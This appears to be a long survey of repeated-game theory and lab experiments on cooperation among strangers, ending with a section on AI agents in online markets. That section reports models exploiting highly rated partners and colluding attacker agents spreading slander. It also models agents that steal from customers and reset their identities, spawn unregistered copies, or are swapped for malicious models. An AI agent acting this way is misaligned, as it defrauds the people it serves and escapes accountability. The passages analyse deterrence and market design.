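At δ = 0.99, a member's own period makes up 1 percent of the payoff she cares about, and her descendants' periods make up the rest. She can refuse to let others exploit her, but she can't make her descendants refuse. Although she and her successor want the same thing, after some histories in these equilibria she has no way to pass on information that matters for the future, and members of the same generation end up with conflicting beliefs about the past. Anderlini and colleagues prove that every payoff that players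 who live forever couldn't reach depends on such a failure of "Inter-Generational Agreement". Adding public messages wouldn't rule these equilibria out, because players could ignore the messages.

### One bit that links two meetings

A very short record can still support cooperation if it helps a player predict what the partner is about to do. In Li and Lukyanov (2025), *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, each person plays the prisoner's dilemma twice, first when young with an old partner and then when old with a young one. Anyone who defects against a cooperator gets a stigma, which only the next partner sees. A share π of the population is honest, meaning they cooperate with partners without a stigma and defect against those with one. The others are strategic, and each privately knows their own loss l, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

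Strategic people always defect when old. Honest people never get a stigma, so an old partner who has one must be strategic and will defect. A young player therefore strictly prefers to defect too, and doing so gives her no stigma. This makes the punishment credible without relying on the indifference that Bhaskar found fragile.

A strategic young player's real decision is whether to cooperate with an old partner who has a clear record. Suppose she expects all young people to cooperate with such partners. If her partner is honest, cheating brings her 1 + g now and nothing later. Cooperating brings her 1 now and 1 + g when she is old and cheats a young partner, so she is better off by 1. If her partner is strategic, she loses l by cooperating. Even someone with l = 1 will cooperate if at least half the population is honest. As in the club, people behave well when young partly so that they can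 shirk later.

If no strategic young player cooperates, a clear record is worth less, because only honest young players will trust its owner. So if π is at most g/(1 + g), no strategic player wants to be the first to cooperate.

With g = 0.5, each π has a single equilibrium. No strategic young player cooperates if at most a third of the population is honest, and all do if at least half is. If 40 percent is honest, about 41 percent of strategic young players cooperate when they meet a partner with a clear record.

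With g = 2 and an honest share between one half and two thirds, the outcome depends on initial expectations. If 60 percent of people are honest, strategic young players will all end up cooperating if they start out expecting more than about 24 percent of strategic young players to cooperate, and will all end up defecting if they expect less. With 55 percent honest, the threshold is about 45 percent, so cooperation is easier to reach when more people are honest.

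Forgiveness reduces cooperation in this model. With g = 0.5 and 60 percent honest, strategic young players all cooperate only if the chance that someone clears a stigma before the next match is at most about 22 percent. None of them cooperate if every stigma disappears. But the model leaves out accidental defections, which are the main reason to forgive.

### Do people use the next generation's threat?

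Offerman and colleagues tested the chain of gifts with 77 participants at Tilburg University. They lined people up in random order, and after each choice the line continued with 90 percent probability. Each participant made at most one choice and could see all earlier choices. Universal giving was therefore an equilibrium, but only 5 of 31 choices were gifts.

In other sessions, the instructions included advice from an earlier participant to give if everyone before had given and to refuse otherwise. The share of gifts rose from 16 to 37 percent (11 of 30), but with four lines in each condition, the difference was only marginally significant.

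Participants also wrote down a complete strategy before playing. Without the advice, 28 of 39 chose always to refuse, and only two wrote a rule that punished refusals. With the advice, 20 of 38 wrote such a rule, but 16 still always refused. Offerman and colleagues then simulated how the strategies would interact in a million random orders. Giving started at 37 percent with the advice and soon fell to 7 percent, below the roughly 18 percent without it. More people were willing to cooperate conditionally, but the unconditional refusers kept triggering the conditional cooperators' punishments. Cooperation would have reached about 23 percent if those who took the advice had used a rule that excused people for refusing a refuser. Even then, always refusing earned at least as much on average and carried less risk.

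The participants had no chance to learn from experience, though the same is true of most people deciding how to treat their parents.

*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) tests Cremer's idea more directly. It compares two types of two-member organization, one that replaces its members one at a time and one that replaces both at once. Newcomers to the overlapping organizations responded to what had happened before they joined, as the theory requires. But this didn't raise cooperation much, so the experiment gives the theory weak support at best.

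Turnover had a clearer effect in Duffy and Lafky (2015), *Birth, death and public good provision*, though threats had little to do with it. The experiment put 152 students in groups of four. Each period, they divided 100 tokens between a private account, which paid them 10 cents per token, and a public account, which paid every member 4 cents per token. Some groups stayed together for 12 periods. Others ran for 36 periods and replaced one member every three periods, and nobody stayed longer than 12.

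| Share of tokens contributed | Fixed groups | Groups with turnover |
|---|---|---|
| In a group's first period, or a newcomer's first | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| All periods | 22.5% | 26.5% |
| In a member's twelfth and last period | 4.9% | 16.2% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, but contributions also declined more slowly in the groups with turnover. In both kinds of group, the only equilibrium was to contribute nothing, since everyone knew when they would leave and newcomers saw nothing of the past. Duffy and Lafky suggest that older members were reciprocating the generosity of newcomers, who contributed about as much late in the session as early on. The experiment therefore shows that new members can slow the decline of cooperation, but not that people cooperate because they fear what the next generation will do.

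Kandori and Obayashi's field study, *On the Mechanics of Human Cooperation*, examines a Japanese community union whose members help one another in disputes with employers. The union has resolved about 3,000 disputes, although members come and go often and know little about who has helped whom. Their later *Cooperation and Dynamic Network Formation* compares the union to a belief-free equilibrium, in which members needn't know what others have seen. Such equilibria usually rely on members being indifferent between actions, so Bhaskar's argument implies that small differences between members should undermine them. Perhaps the union survives because some members like to help. In the theory, these members would count as commitment types, though of the opposite kind from those that ruin contagion.

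## Laboratory experiments with randomly matched strangers

Observers of a community like the Japanese union can't easily tell whether its members help because they fear the consequences of refusing or because they like helping. In a laboratory, experimenters can control who meets whom and what each person knows. They pay volunteers according to their score in the prisoner's dilemma, keep them anonymous, and use a computer to pair them randomly again after every round.

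### Imitating an endless game

Experiments have to end, but the threat of contagion deters nobody if players know which round is the last. Experimenters therefore end the game at random, a method that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced in 1978. In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008), the computer drew a number from 1 to 100 after each round, showed it to everyone, and continued the game if it was 90 or less. Players could therefore expect nine more rounds, however many they had already played. To a player who cares only about average earnings, a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 times the same payoff now, so the continuation probability takes the place of δ. The number on the screen could also serve as the signal for Ellison's amnesty.

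Real players may not think about the stopping rule in this way. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against a robot that they knew would defect forever after a single defection. Some cooperated at first and then defected, perhaps because they thought the game was about to end. The paper also mentions evidence that people respond to how long earlier games lasted. Camera and Casari found this among strangers, who cooperated more after a long game.

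The group must also be small enough, and the continuation probability δ high enough, for contagion to be an equilibrium. Otherwise we couldn't tell from a lack of cooperation whether people use contagion when it could work. Duffy and Ochs paid each player 20 cents for mutual cooperation and 10 cents for mutual defection. A lone defector got 30 cents and the partner got nothing, so g = l = 1. With these payoffs, contagion deters cheating if δ is at least 0.74 in a group of six and 0.82 in a group of 14. Victims are also willing to punish, because g is large. Duffy and Ochs checked that contagion was a sequential equilibrium at δ = 0.9 for every even group size up to 30.

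### Fixed partners and strangers

Duffy and Ochs ran sessions with 344 students in all. Each session had about 100 rounds, divided into roughly ten games. In some sessions, students kept the same partner throughout a game. In others, they met a random member of the group each round and learned nothing about that person's past.

| Share of choices that were cooperative | First round of the first game | Whole session | Second half of the session |
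|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs, groups of 14 | 48% | 55% | 63% |
| Random matching, groups of 14 | 43% | 8% | 5% |
| Fixed pairs, groups of 6 | 50% | 51% | 63% |
| Random matching, groups of 6 | 56% | 15% | 12% |

People behaved similarly at first under both kinds of matching, but with experience those in fixed pairs cooperated more and those matched with strangers almost stopped cooperating. The difference between groups of six and 14 was not statistically significant, but with only three or four sessions of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

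Cooperative habits didn't carry over from one kind of matching to the other. When Duffy and Ochs switched groups from fixed pairs to random matching partway through a session, cooperation collapsed almost immediately. Groups that switched from random matching to fixed pairs soon cooperated at high rates.

Many of the strangers were willing to cooperate if enough others did. Duffy and Ochs asked another 42 people how many of the other 13 in their session would have to cooperate in a one-off game before they would cooperate themselves. A third said they would never cooperate, and the median answer among the rest was eight. Only 11 of the 42 then cooperated in the one-off game, and cooperation averaged 4 percent in the random-matching games that followed.

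Duffy and Ochs could correctly predict 89 percent of choices in the later games by combining these answers with people's forecasts of what the others would do. Predicting that everyone would always defect would have been more accurate, at about 96 percent.

### Groups of four

Camera and Casari found much more cooperation among strangers. Each of their 160 students played five games in groups of four, with a continuation probability of 0.95, and never met the same person in two games. The experiment had four versions, with 40 students in each.

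| What players could see or do | Cooperation in first rounds | Cooperation in all rounds | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| See only their own matches | 73.5% | 59.5% | 60% |
| See everyone's actions, without identities | 70.5% | 58.6% | 59% |
| See only their own matches, but pay to punish | 84.5% | 74.2% | 65% |
| See everyone's actions, with identities | 87.0% | 81.5% | 82% |

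In the first version, the one Kandori's theory describes, cooperation rose from 55 percent in the first two games to 67 percent in the last two.

Showing subjects everyone's actions, but not who took them, made no difference to cooperation. In theory it should help, because it lowers the δ needed to deter cheating from 0.44 to 0.25.

Costly punishment did help, although in theory it shouldn't matter. After seeing the partner's choice, a player could pay 5 points to take 10 from the partner. A selfish player gains nothing from this, since nobody else sees it and the partner may not come back for several rounds. But cooperators punished 58 percent of their partners' defections.

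Cooperators who had punished a defector cooperated again in the next round 76 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those who had not. Perhaps punishing the defector directly made people less inclined to retaliate against their next partner, but those who chose to punish may also have already been more committed to cooperation. The cost of punishing offset much of the benefit, so the share of possible gains that participants earned rose by only about 6 percentage points.

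### Why the two experiments disagree

Strangers cooperated 59.5 percent of the time in Camera and Casari's groups of four, but only 7.5 percent in Duffy and Ochs's groups of 14. Camera and Casari point to their smaller groups, longer average games, and payoffs that made cheating less tempting (g was 1/3 instead of 1).

Group size seems to explain much of the gap. Camera and Casari also had groups of 14 play a single game as strangers, and cooperation averaged only 23.6 percent. About 55 percent cooperated in the first round, so most of the drop in cooperation came after that.

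Full cooperation was still an equilibrium in these larger groups, but permanent contagion could not support it. With Camera and Casari's payoffs, a victim who thought that only one other player was infected would want to punish only if l were at least about 1.8, but l was 1/3. The players would have needed something like Ellison's amnesty, and 14 people who couldn't talk seem very unlikely to have all started using the computer's random number that way.

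Larger groups are also more likely to include somebody who always defects. Bigoni, Camera and Casari, in *Strategies of cooperation and punishment among students and clerical workers*, estimate that about 24 percent of the students in the first version always defected. At that rate, about a third of groups of four and 2 percent of groups of 14 would have no such person.

Experience may explain some of the remaining difference. Duffy and Ochs's participants faced the same 13 people in every game, so someone who had lost faith in the group had no reason to regain it. Cooperation often rose briefly when a new game began, but these rises became smaller as the people who had tried cooperating again gave up. Camera and Casari's participants, by contrast, started each game with three people they had not met before.

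No experiment has yet separated all these causes. The groups of 14 in the two experiments also differed in temptation, continuation probability and number of games, so any of these differences could explain the gap between 23.6 and 7.5 percent.

### What people do after being cheated

To find out how people punished, Camera and Casari estimated how a player's chance of cooperating changed after a partner defected. In the basic version, it fell by 46 percentage points in the next round and was 55 points lower more than five rounds later. On average, people seemed to follow the contagion strategy, with no sign of forgiveness, but about 40 percent of actions didn't fit that strategy.

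Individual behavior varies widely around the average. *Cooperative Strategies in Groups of Strangers* finds that a strategy of permanent punishment describes the group's behavior well but individual behavior badly. The published version, *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2012), also reports that people did not get better with experience at coordinating on cooperative strategies.

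Bigoni and colleagues estimated how common each of 12 strategies was by finding the mix most likely to produce the observed choices, assuming people sometimes make mistakes. They compared 80 students from Camera and Casari's experiment with 80 clerical workers at the same university, half of whom could pay to punish.

| Estimated share of players | Students | Workers | Students who could punish | Workers who could punish |
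|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 24% | 37% | 8% | 25% |
| Always cooperate | 18% | 16% | 12% | 26% |
| Defect forever after one defection (contagion) | 6% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Defect forever, but only after two or three defections | 23% | 17% | 31% | 23% |
| Defect for a while, then forgive | 30% | 20% | 42% | 20% |

Few people in either group used the contagion strategy. More than half of the students used a milder one, defecting only after a second or third defection or returning to cooperation after a few rounds. These estimates are rough because the strategies often prescribe the same action. For example, a player who never meets a defector acts the same way under all of them except "always defect".

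The share of students who always defected fell from 24 to 8 percent when players could pay to punish. Most of the 24 percent were therefore probably not true commitment types.

The workers cooperated less often than the students, by 16 percentage points without punishment and 11 points with it. They were also less likely to punish. Earlier experiments had usually found students to be the less cooperative group, though mostly in games with a known end. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that clerical work, which emphasizes individual tasks, may have made this group unusual. Also, some of the students but none of the workers had taken part in an economics experiment before.

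### Playing among robots

People might fail to cooperate either because they don't understand the threat of contagion or because they doubt that others will carry it out. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, removed this doubt by having people play with robots. Each community had 12 members. In the simplest version, 11 were robots that used the contagion strategy, and the human player knew this.

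Players met in groups of two, three or six, drawn at random each round, and each game continued with probability 0.75. Each player earned 1 if everyone in the match cooperated. A player always earned a fixed amount more by defecting than by cooperating.

| People and robots | Players per match | Gain from defecting | Is contagion an equilibrium? | Cooperation by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 11 | 2 | 0.3 | Yes | 69% |
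| 1 and 11 | 2 | 0.5 | No | 36% |
| 1 and 11 | 3 | 0.6 | No | 44% |
| 1 and 11 | 6 | 0.5 | Yes | 80% |
| 1 and 11 | 6 | 0.6 | Yes | 80% |
| 2 and 10 | 6 | 0.5 | Yes | 42% |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 0.5 | Yes | 6% and 10% (two sessions) |

Larger matches make cheating less attractive. In a match of six, five others see a defection at once, and the punishment reaches almost everyone within a round or two. People who faced only robots responded to this, and in matches of six with a gain of 0.5, their cooperation rose to 87 percent in the second half of the session. They were told the robots' rule but not how fast defection would spread, so they seem to have learned this by playing.

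When more people replaced robots, cooperation fell sharply even though full cooperation remained an equilibrium. With two people per community, three of the nine pairs always cooperated in the last three games, three never did, and the other three cooperated some of the time. Duffy and Xie attribute the fall to uncertainty about what the other people would do.

Contagion also contributed. If one of six people defects, the robots soon punish the other five, however willing they were to cooperate, and those five can do very little to contain the defection. The robot experiment shows that the threat of punishment can deter people who are certain of it, but also that one person's defection can easily ruin cooperation for everyone.

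### What people do with a partner's record

Records could raise cooperation by letting people avoid punishing the innocent. In further sessions with groups of 14, Duffy and Ochs gave people one of two pieces of information before each choice. Some saw what their partner had done in the previous round, a first-order record of one action. Cooperation averaged 17 percent with this record, compared with 8 percent without information. Others saw the average payoff in their partner's previous match, which showed how many of the two players had defected, but not which one if only one had. Cooperation was 18 percent with this information, and only this increase was statistically significant.

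The first kind of record could in theory have supported full cooperation, because Duffy and Ochs's payoffs and continuation probability are the same as in the earlier example of Takahashi's equilibrium. But that equilibrium requires players to cooperate with defectors exactly 4/9 of the time, and nothing would lead real people to do so.

Duffy and Ochs think their results support the view that medieval trade needed institutions to make reputations public. The failure of anonymous cooperation fits this view, but cooperation was also low in the sessions with records. These records covered only one round, while a merchant or judge might have known much more.

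Other experiments suggest that records help at first, or in simpler games. In a 2000 experiment by Steven Schwartz, Richard Young and Kristina Zvinakis, disclosing parts of a partner's history strongly affected initial cooperation, according to Duffy and Ochs. But cooperation fell from 25 percent in the first two games to 11 percent in the later ones, according to Camera and Casari. Duffy and Xie report that in a 2013 experiment with a trust game, information about past play significantly increased trust and reciprocity. Only the trusted player can cheat in such a game, so in theory first-order records are enough.

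Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels studied a game in which one person could give up a small payoff so that the other received a larger one. The number of rounds was fixed, so selfish players should never have given. When giving was expensive, people gave much more often if they could see how the recipient had behaved before. Giving rose further when they also learned about the recipient's previous partner, as one would expect if such second-order records help people tell cheating from justified refusal.

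Players had the most information in Camera and Casari's fourth version, where they could look up everything each person had done and to whom. They were much less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cheated them personally, but largely ignored what a partner had done to others. This is the partner-by-partner threat, which with Camera and Casari's payoffs requires δ of at least 0.5 among four players, but 0.997 among 1,000. The 81.5 percent cooperation in this version is therefore weak evidence that public records would work in a large market.

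People may also respond more to good records than to bad ones. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed players how their current opponent had behaved in an earlier experiment. Cooperative histories increased trust, but uncooperative ones didn't reduce it. The game had a known end, and players could no longer change their records. If people behaved the same way in a market, a bad record would deter cheating only because cheaters would lose any extra business that a good record would have brought.

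### From the laboratory to large populations

Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the low cooperation in Duffy and Ochs's groups is consistent with Kandori's theorem. The result shows that 14 people who can't talk to each other are unlikely to find the cooperative equilibrium in 100 rounds. A real community has years to settle on a norm, and its members can explain the norm to newcomers. In the chain-of-gifts experiment, advice from even one earlier participant changed the strategies people chose.

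Camera and Casari also treat the 50 groups in each version as separate observations, although the same 40 students formed all of them. They acknowledge that only the groups in the first game are strictly independent, so their tests probably overstate how certain the differences are.

A larger population would need longer games. Among 14 players, a defection reaches nearly everyone within about six rounds, and a game with a continuation probability of 0.95 will usually last that long. Among a million players it takes more than 20 rounds, and the chance that the same game lasts another 20 rounds is only 36 percent. Experimenters could raise the continuation probability, but a large group would still almost certainly include people who defect from the start. The groups of four are therefore a poor guide to what a crowd of anonymous strangers would do, and the groups of 14 give little reason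 to expect cooperation.

Most people's dealings also fall between the two kinds of matching in these experiments. Camera and Gioffré point out that research has focused on partners who never change and those who change every period, whereas employees often work with an unfamiliar colleague for a while and then move to another team. None of these experiments tested whether such temporary partnerships make strangers more cooperative.

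## AI agents that meet strangers and can be copied

In laboratory experiments, anonymous strangers seldom cooperated for long unless their groups were very small. Some strangers in online markets are now AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps, carries them out with software tools and adjusts to the results. Their owners can copy, rename or delete them with almost no effort or expense.

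Markets for such agents already exist. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes three of their building blocks. x402, launched in May 2025, lets programs pay for data and services over the web. ERC-8004 is the public registry whose ratings can cost less than a cent to fake. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports that ERC-8004 had 530,266 registrations and 505,567 ratings by September 1, 2026, but that the ratings came from only 21,872 accounts.

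### How agents treat strangers

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether gossip leads self-interested agents to help strangers. They told each agent to maximize its own long-term payoff. In every round, an agent could help its partner by giving up some of its own payoff, and no two agents met twice. In some sessions, the partner then sent everyone a message about what the agent had done.

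| Model | Help without gossip | Help with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The results for the last three models are very uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues ran each condition only five times and each agent decided whether to help only four times. The gossip was also unusually powerful because it reached everyone at once, like a public rating, whereas the blacklists in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model spread from person to person.

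The agents responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. They generally helped more when the discount factor was higher. When the game had a known end, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mostly refused to help even with gossip. Some chat models kept helping although helping no longer raised their payoff.

Zhu and colleagues also state that without gossip, the only equilibrium is that nobody helps. This is true for an infinite population, but in a finite group that keeps meeting, contagion can also sustain help.

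Zhu and colleagues tested the gossip against deliberate abuse by adding two agents that never helped, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two attackers because they compared what they heard with their own experience. Cooperation fell sharply when agents could send only a 0 or a 1 instead of a written message, unless they had been told which number meant "good".

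Other arrangements may work better than reputation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1. In single games with no added arrangement, all six defected throughout. It then compared four remedies: playing repeatedly with the same partner, meeting new partners who could see an agent's history, letting a mediator choose for the agents, and signing contracts that made payments depend on what each agent did. Contracts and mediation worked best but, unlike the other two, they require someone to carry out the agreement.

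Agents also respond to a stranger's reputation when doing so brings them no later benefit. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five small open models play single rounds against strangers with public scores from −5 to +5. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the ordinary chat models 37 points more often. Telling the models that future partners would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 points among the chat models. When their choices were private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with the top score than against those one point below. They may have been exploiting the most trustworthy partners.

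Agents that learn by trial and error face another difficulty, because a good deed is rewarded only after it has changed what third parties think. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) found that standard training methods produced agents that treated everyone alike. A method that traced how each action would affect the agent's reputation, and therefore how later partners would treat it, earned 99 percent of the payoff from full cooperation. But these agents joined populations that already had a working norm, so they did not have to create one.

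### How models judge others

Language models may also assign the ratings. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another, and asked whether the first person deserved a good reputation. Nearly all the models assigned a good reputation for helping good people and a bad one for refusing to help them.

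The models disagreed about how to treat people with bad reputations. Most fell between image scoring, which condemns every refusal to help, and simple standing, which excuses refusing to help a bad person. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which also condemns helping a bad person. Nearly all the models' verdicts also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested.

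Pires and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 in which the recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up. If everyone shared the same opinions, people cooperated about 96 percent of the time under stern judging, 75 percent under simple standing and 51 percent under image scoring. When each observer formed a private opinion, there was almost no cooperation under Llama's norm but still a moderate amount under norms close to image scoring. The best judge therefore depends on whether the community has a shared record.

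Models can also judge free riders too leniently. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge conduct in groups of three, 50 times for each situation. Explaining how norms deter free riders made the models more likely to approve of withholding help, especially when both other players were bad. But the models approved in only a minority of cases when just one of the others was bad, which is the situation that matters most for stopping free riders early. If such models assigned reputations, good players would have to choose between tolerating a free rider and losing their own reputation.

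Most of the models in these experiments are from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may judge differently. Instructions alone may not fix the problem. When Pires and colleagues told models to maximize cooperation, the models moved toward image scoring, which gives people no reason to punish.

### Who the player is

The theory assumes that whoever gains from cheating also bears the punishment. It is usually obvious who the player is when a person plays, but with an AI agent it could be the running copy, the model that many copies share, or the principal (the person or company the agent acts for).

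Suppose g = 1, δ = 0.9, and a company runs 100 copies of an agent, each with its own label. A copy that cheats gets a bad label and loses future cooperation worth δ/(1 − δ) = 9. But the company can delete that copy and send its business to another, so it loses almost nothing from the punishment.

Now suppose all 100 copies share the company's label. If one copy cheats, the company gains 1 and loses 900. It would do better to have all 100 cheat at once, which gains 100, but this still costs 900. The condition for honesty is therefore

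100g ≤ 100δ/(1 − δ),

which is the same as for a single player. Copying makes no difference if the label belongs to whoever controls the copies.

A shared label is more vulnerable to accidents. At the earlier error rate of one slip in 100,000 moves, a permanent label shared by 100 copies has an even chance of lasting about 690 periods, compared with 69,000 for a single player's label. Large principals therefore need labels that expire or that count how *often* their agents cheat.

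According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), agents can now create copies without registering them or recording the authority under which each one acts. The responsible person is liable afterwards, but "No sanction reaches the agent." This need not matter for community enforcement if the principal decides how the agent behaves.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that punishing human principals won't always be enough, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews and may pursue goals of their own. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which identifies the AI system whose goals led to the action. Thick identity matters because a penalty that falls on some other system gives the one that caused the harm no reason to change.

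Arbel and colleagues' solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. A digital certificate would show which actions were the company's. AIs need resources to achieve almost any goal, so Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and to avoid actions that would make the company liable for damages. Companies whose AIs failed to do this would eventually run out of money.

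This would make the A-corp the player, no matter how many copies worked for it. But the argument depends on AIs having no easier way to get resources, because an agent that could get computing power elsewhere would have less to lose from its company's bankruptcy. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough and discuss legal mandates.

### Patience in agents that don't last

Software can trade much faster than people, so future trades come sooner and are discounted less. Again with a discount of 5 percent a year, the partner-by-partner threat works in groups of up to about 7,000 at one trade a day. At one trade a second, it would work in groups of up to about 600 million, which is more than the number of buyers on eBay.

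Even if agents traded once a second, two given agents in a population of 600 million would meet only about once every 19 years, and few agents will keep the same identity for that long. Speed helps contagion and gossip more than it helps enforcement that relies on the same two agents meeting again. Among 147 million agents trading at that rate, a defection would reach nearly everyone in about half a minute. Under permanent contagion, one accident could therefore end all cooperation before a person had time to intervene.

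An agent that its principal will delete after the current task has no future of its own, so the threat of later punishment can't deter it. But the principal may have a long future. If the principal chooses the agent's instructions and bears the loss from any punishment, deterrence depends on the principal's patience.

The wording of an agent's instructions can also affect how it weighs the future. Jung and colleagues reminded some models that the best move in one round might not give the highest total score. One reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, cooperated with generous opponents 53 percentage points more often than with exploitative ones before the reminder, and 80 points more often after it. The same reminder didn't help an ordinary chat model. A principal could therefore make some agents more or less patient by changing a sentence, and their partners would not see the change.

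Principals also replace the models behind their agents. Suppose δ = 0.99 and each model has a 5 percent chance of being replaced each period. If the record carries over to the new model, punishment can deter cheating for temptations up to g = 99. If every new model starts with a clean record, a cheater is punished only until the next replacement, and the limit falls to about 16. If an agent knows that its record will be cleared tomorrow, the threat of punishment can't deter it from cheating today, just as it can't deter a member of the five-person club in the final year.

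Carrying the record over to a new model preserves the principal's incentive, but the record then describes the old model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) identifies a threat in which someone replaces the model behind an existing identity with an altered or malicious one. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that even the same model can behave differently with other instructions or a different history. A customer may therefore have good reason to trust the principal's intentions without knowing how well the new agent works.

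### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

An agent that can change its name may still behave well, since a new name attracts little business. Gatta and colleagues ask when this is enough to keep it honest. In their model, a higher average score and a longer record bring in more business. An honest agent earns a fee on that business and can spend money on better service to improve its score. An agent can also steal part of what customers entrust to it, pay to set up a new identity, and start again with little business.

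The main idea is easiest to see in a limiting case that they solve exactly, where reputations hardly change from one period to the next. Let v be the agent's business per period, f its fee, θ the share it could steal, K the cost of resetting its identity, and v₀ the business a new identity attracts. Permanent honesty is worth fv/(1 − δ). Stealing once and then staying honest is worth

θv − K + δfv₀/(1 − δ).

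So the agent doesn't steal if

K ≥ [θ − f/(1 − δ)]v + δfv₀/(1 − δ).

In Gatta and colleagues' numerical examples, the fee is 6 percent and the agent can steal 70 percent. The table applies the condition to these values, with δ = 0.9 and $10 of business for a new identity.

| Business per period | Value of staying honest | Gain from one theft | Reset cost needed to deter theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $60 | $70 | $15 |
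| $1,000 | $600 | $700 | $105 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 | $1,005 |

A flat reset cost of $50 would deter the smallest agent but not the other two. The agents with the best reputations are the most tempted to steal, because customers trust them with more money, although they also have the most future business to lose. The gain from stealing exceeds the value of that future business if θ is larger than f/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.95, an agent with $1,000 of business would earn $1,200 by staying honest, and would not steal even if a new identity were free.

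That result assumes that a new identity's business never grows. If the new identity could win back the full $1,000 of business after five periods, deterring theft at δ = 0.95 would require a reset cost of about $385. A site that helps newcomers build a reputation quickly therefore also helps cheaters recover.

Agents can also put up a stake that they lose if they cheat. The earlier example had δ = 0.9, business of $1,000 and a reset cost of $50. If the agent also puts up a stake of $200, which costs $6 per period to keep locked up, staying honest is worth $540 and stealing is worth about $455, so the agent stays honest. Unlike the flat reset cost, the stake grows with the agent's business.

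But the $6 comes out of an honest agent's earnings. Gatta and colleagues find that larger stakes never improve honest agents' service and may worsen it, because attracting more business becomes less profitable. They also find that forcing a cheater to start over generally deters cheating better than lowering its score, which leaves it with part of its old reputation. These results assume that customers or the site can tell when an agent has cheated.

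### Tying agents to their principals

Principal binding links every agent to an identified person or organization. It would stop cheaters from escaping a bad record by renaming or deleting an agent, and it would make principals bear the consequences of what their agents' copies do. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* also lists owners denying responsibility as a threat, and principal binding would make that harder.

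For this to work, the link has to cover more than a name. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose binding together the responsible user, the agent's code and a public identity that others can hold to account. *AI Identity* points out that hundreds of simultaneous copies could present the same credential and each cast a vote or leave a rating. It suggests using secure hardware to tie each credential to a particular running copy. Ratings would also have to be counted by principal, or someone could still obtain a hundred valid credentials and leave a hundred ratings.

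Websites can ask people to prove that they are unique, for example with a biometric scan. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for agents because they have no body and cost almost nothing to duplicate. Someone has to check who is behind them. How to do this without giving one registrar all the power is still an open problem. Zhang, Ma and their colleagues also warn that central registries may become bottlenecks when agents work across many networks.

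Binding reduces privacy. If all of Ann's agents show the same credential, the sellers they deal with could combine their records and learn what she buys, whom she hires and when she is short of money. Friedman and Resnick's certified pseudonyms would reduce this problem by giving her a different name in each community. But a cheater could then start again with a clean record in every new community. Linking the names would prevent this, but honest people would lose privacy too.

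Requiring verified identity could also make markets less open. A person without accepted documents, or a small developer in a country that the registrar doesn't serve, might be unable to take part. A site could admit unverified agents for small payments and require a credential or a stake for larger ones. Honest newcomers would still be at some disadvantage, but they wouldn't need to identify themselves to buy something for one cent.

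### Copies that fail together

Sugaya and Wolitzky's anti-folk theorem for anonymous players assumes that the number of players who always defect is hard to predict. This is reasonable if people become defectors independently, but copies of one model may all have the same flaw. Sugaya and Wolitzky don't discuss software copies, so the point about copies is an inference from their condition.

In the earlier example of 1,000 players, each player independently had a 1 percent chance of always defecting, which limited the average payoff to 0.25. Suppose instead that all 1,000 agents run on the same model, which has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that makes every copy defect. The expected number of defectors is still ten, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. If the model is sound, a single defector is noticeable, and patient agents can cooperate fully. Counting the 1 percent chance that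 everyone defects, the average payoff is about 0.99.

Copies from the same source would therefore avoid the theorem's limit, but with an occasional total failure. They lose this advantage if each owner also has an independent 1 percent chance of telling an agent to cheat. Then even when the model is sound, the number of defectors is as unpredictable as before, so the limit of 0.25 applies again. The risk of total failure also remains. This seems closer to a real market, since different owners give their agents different instructions.

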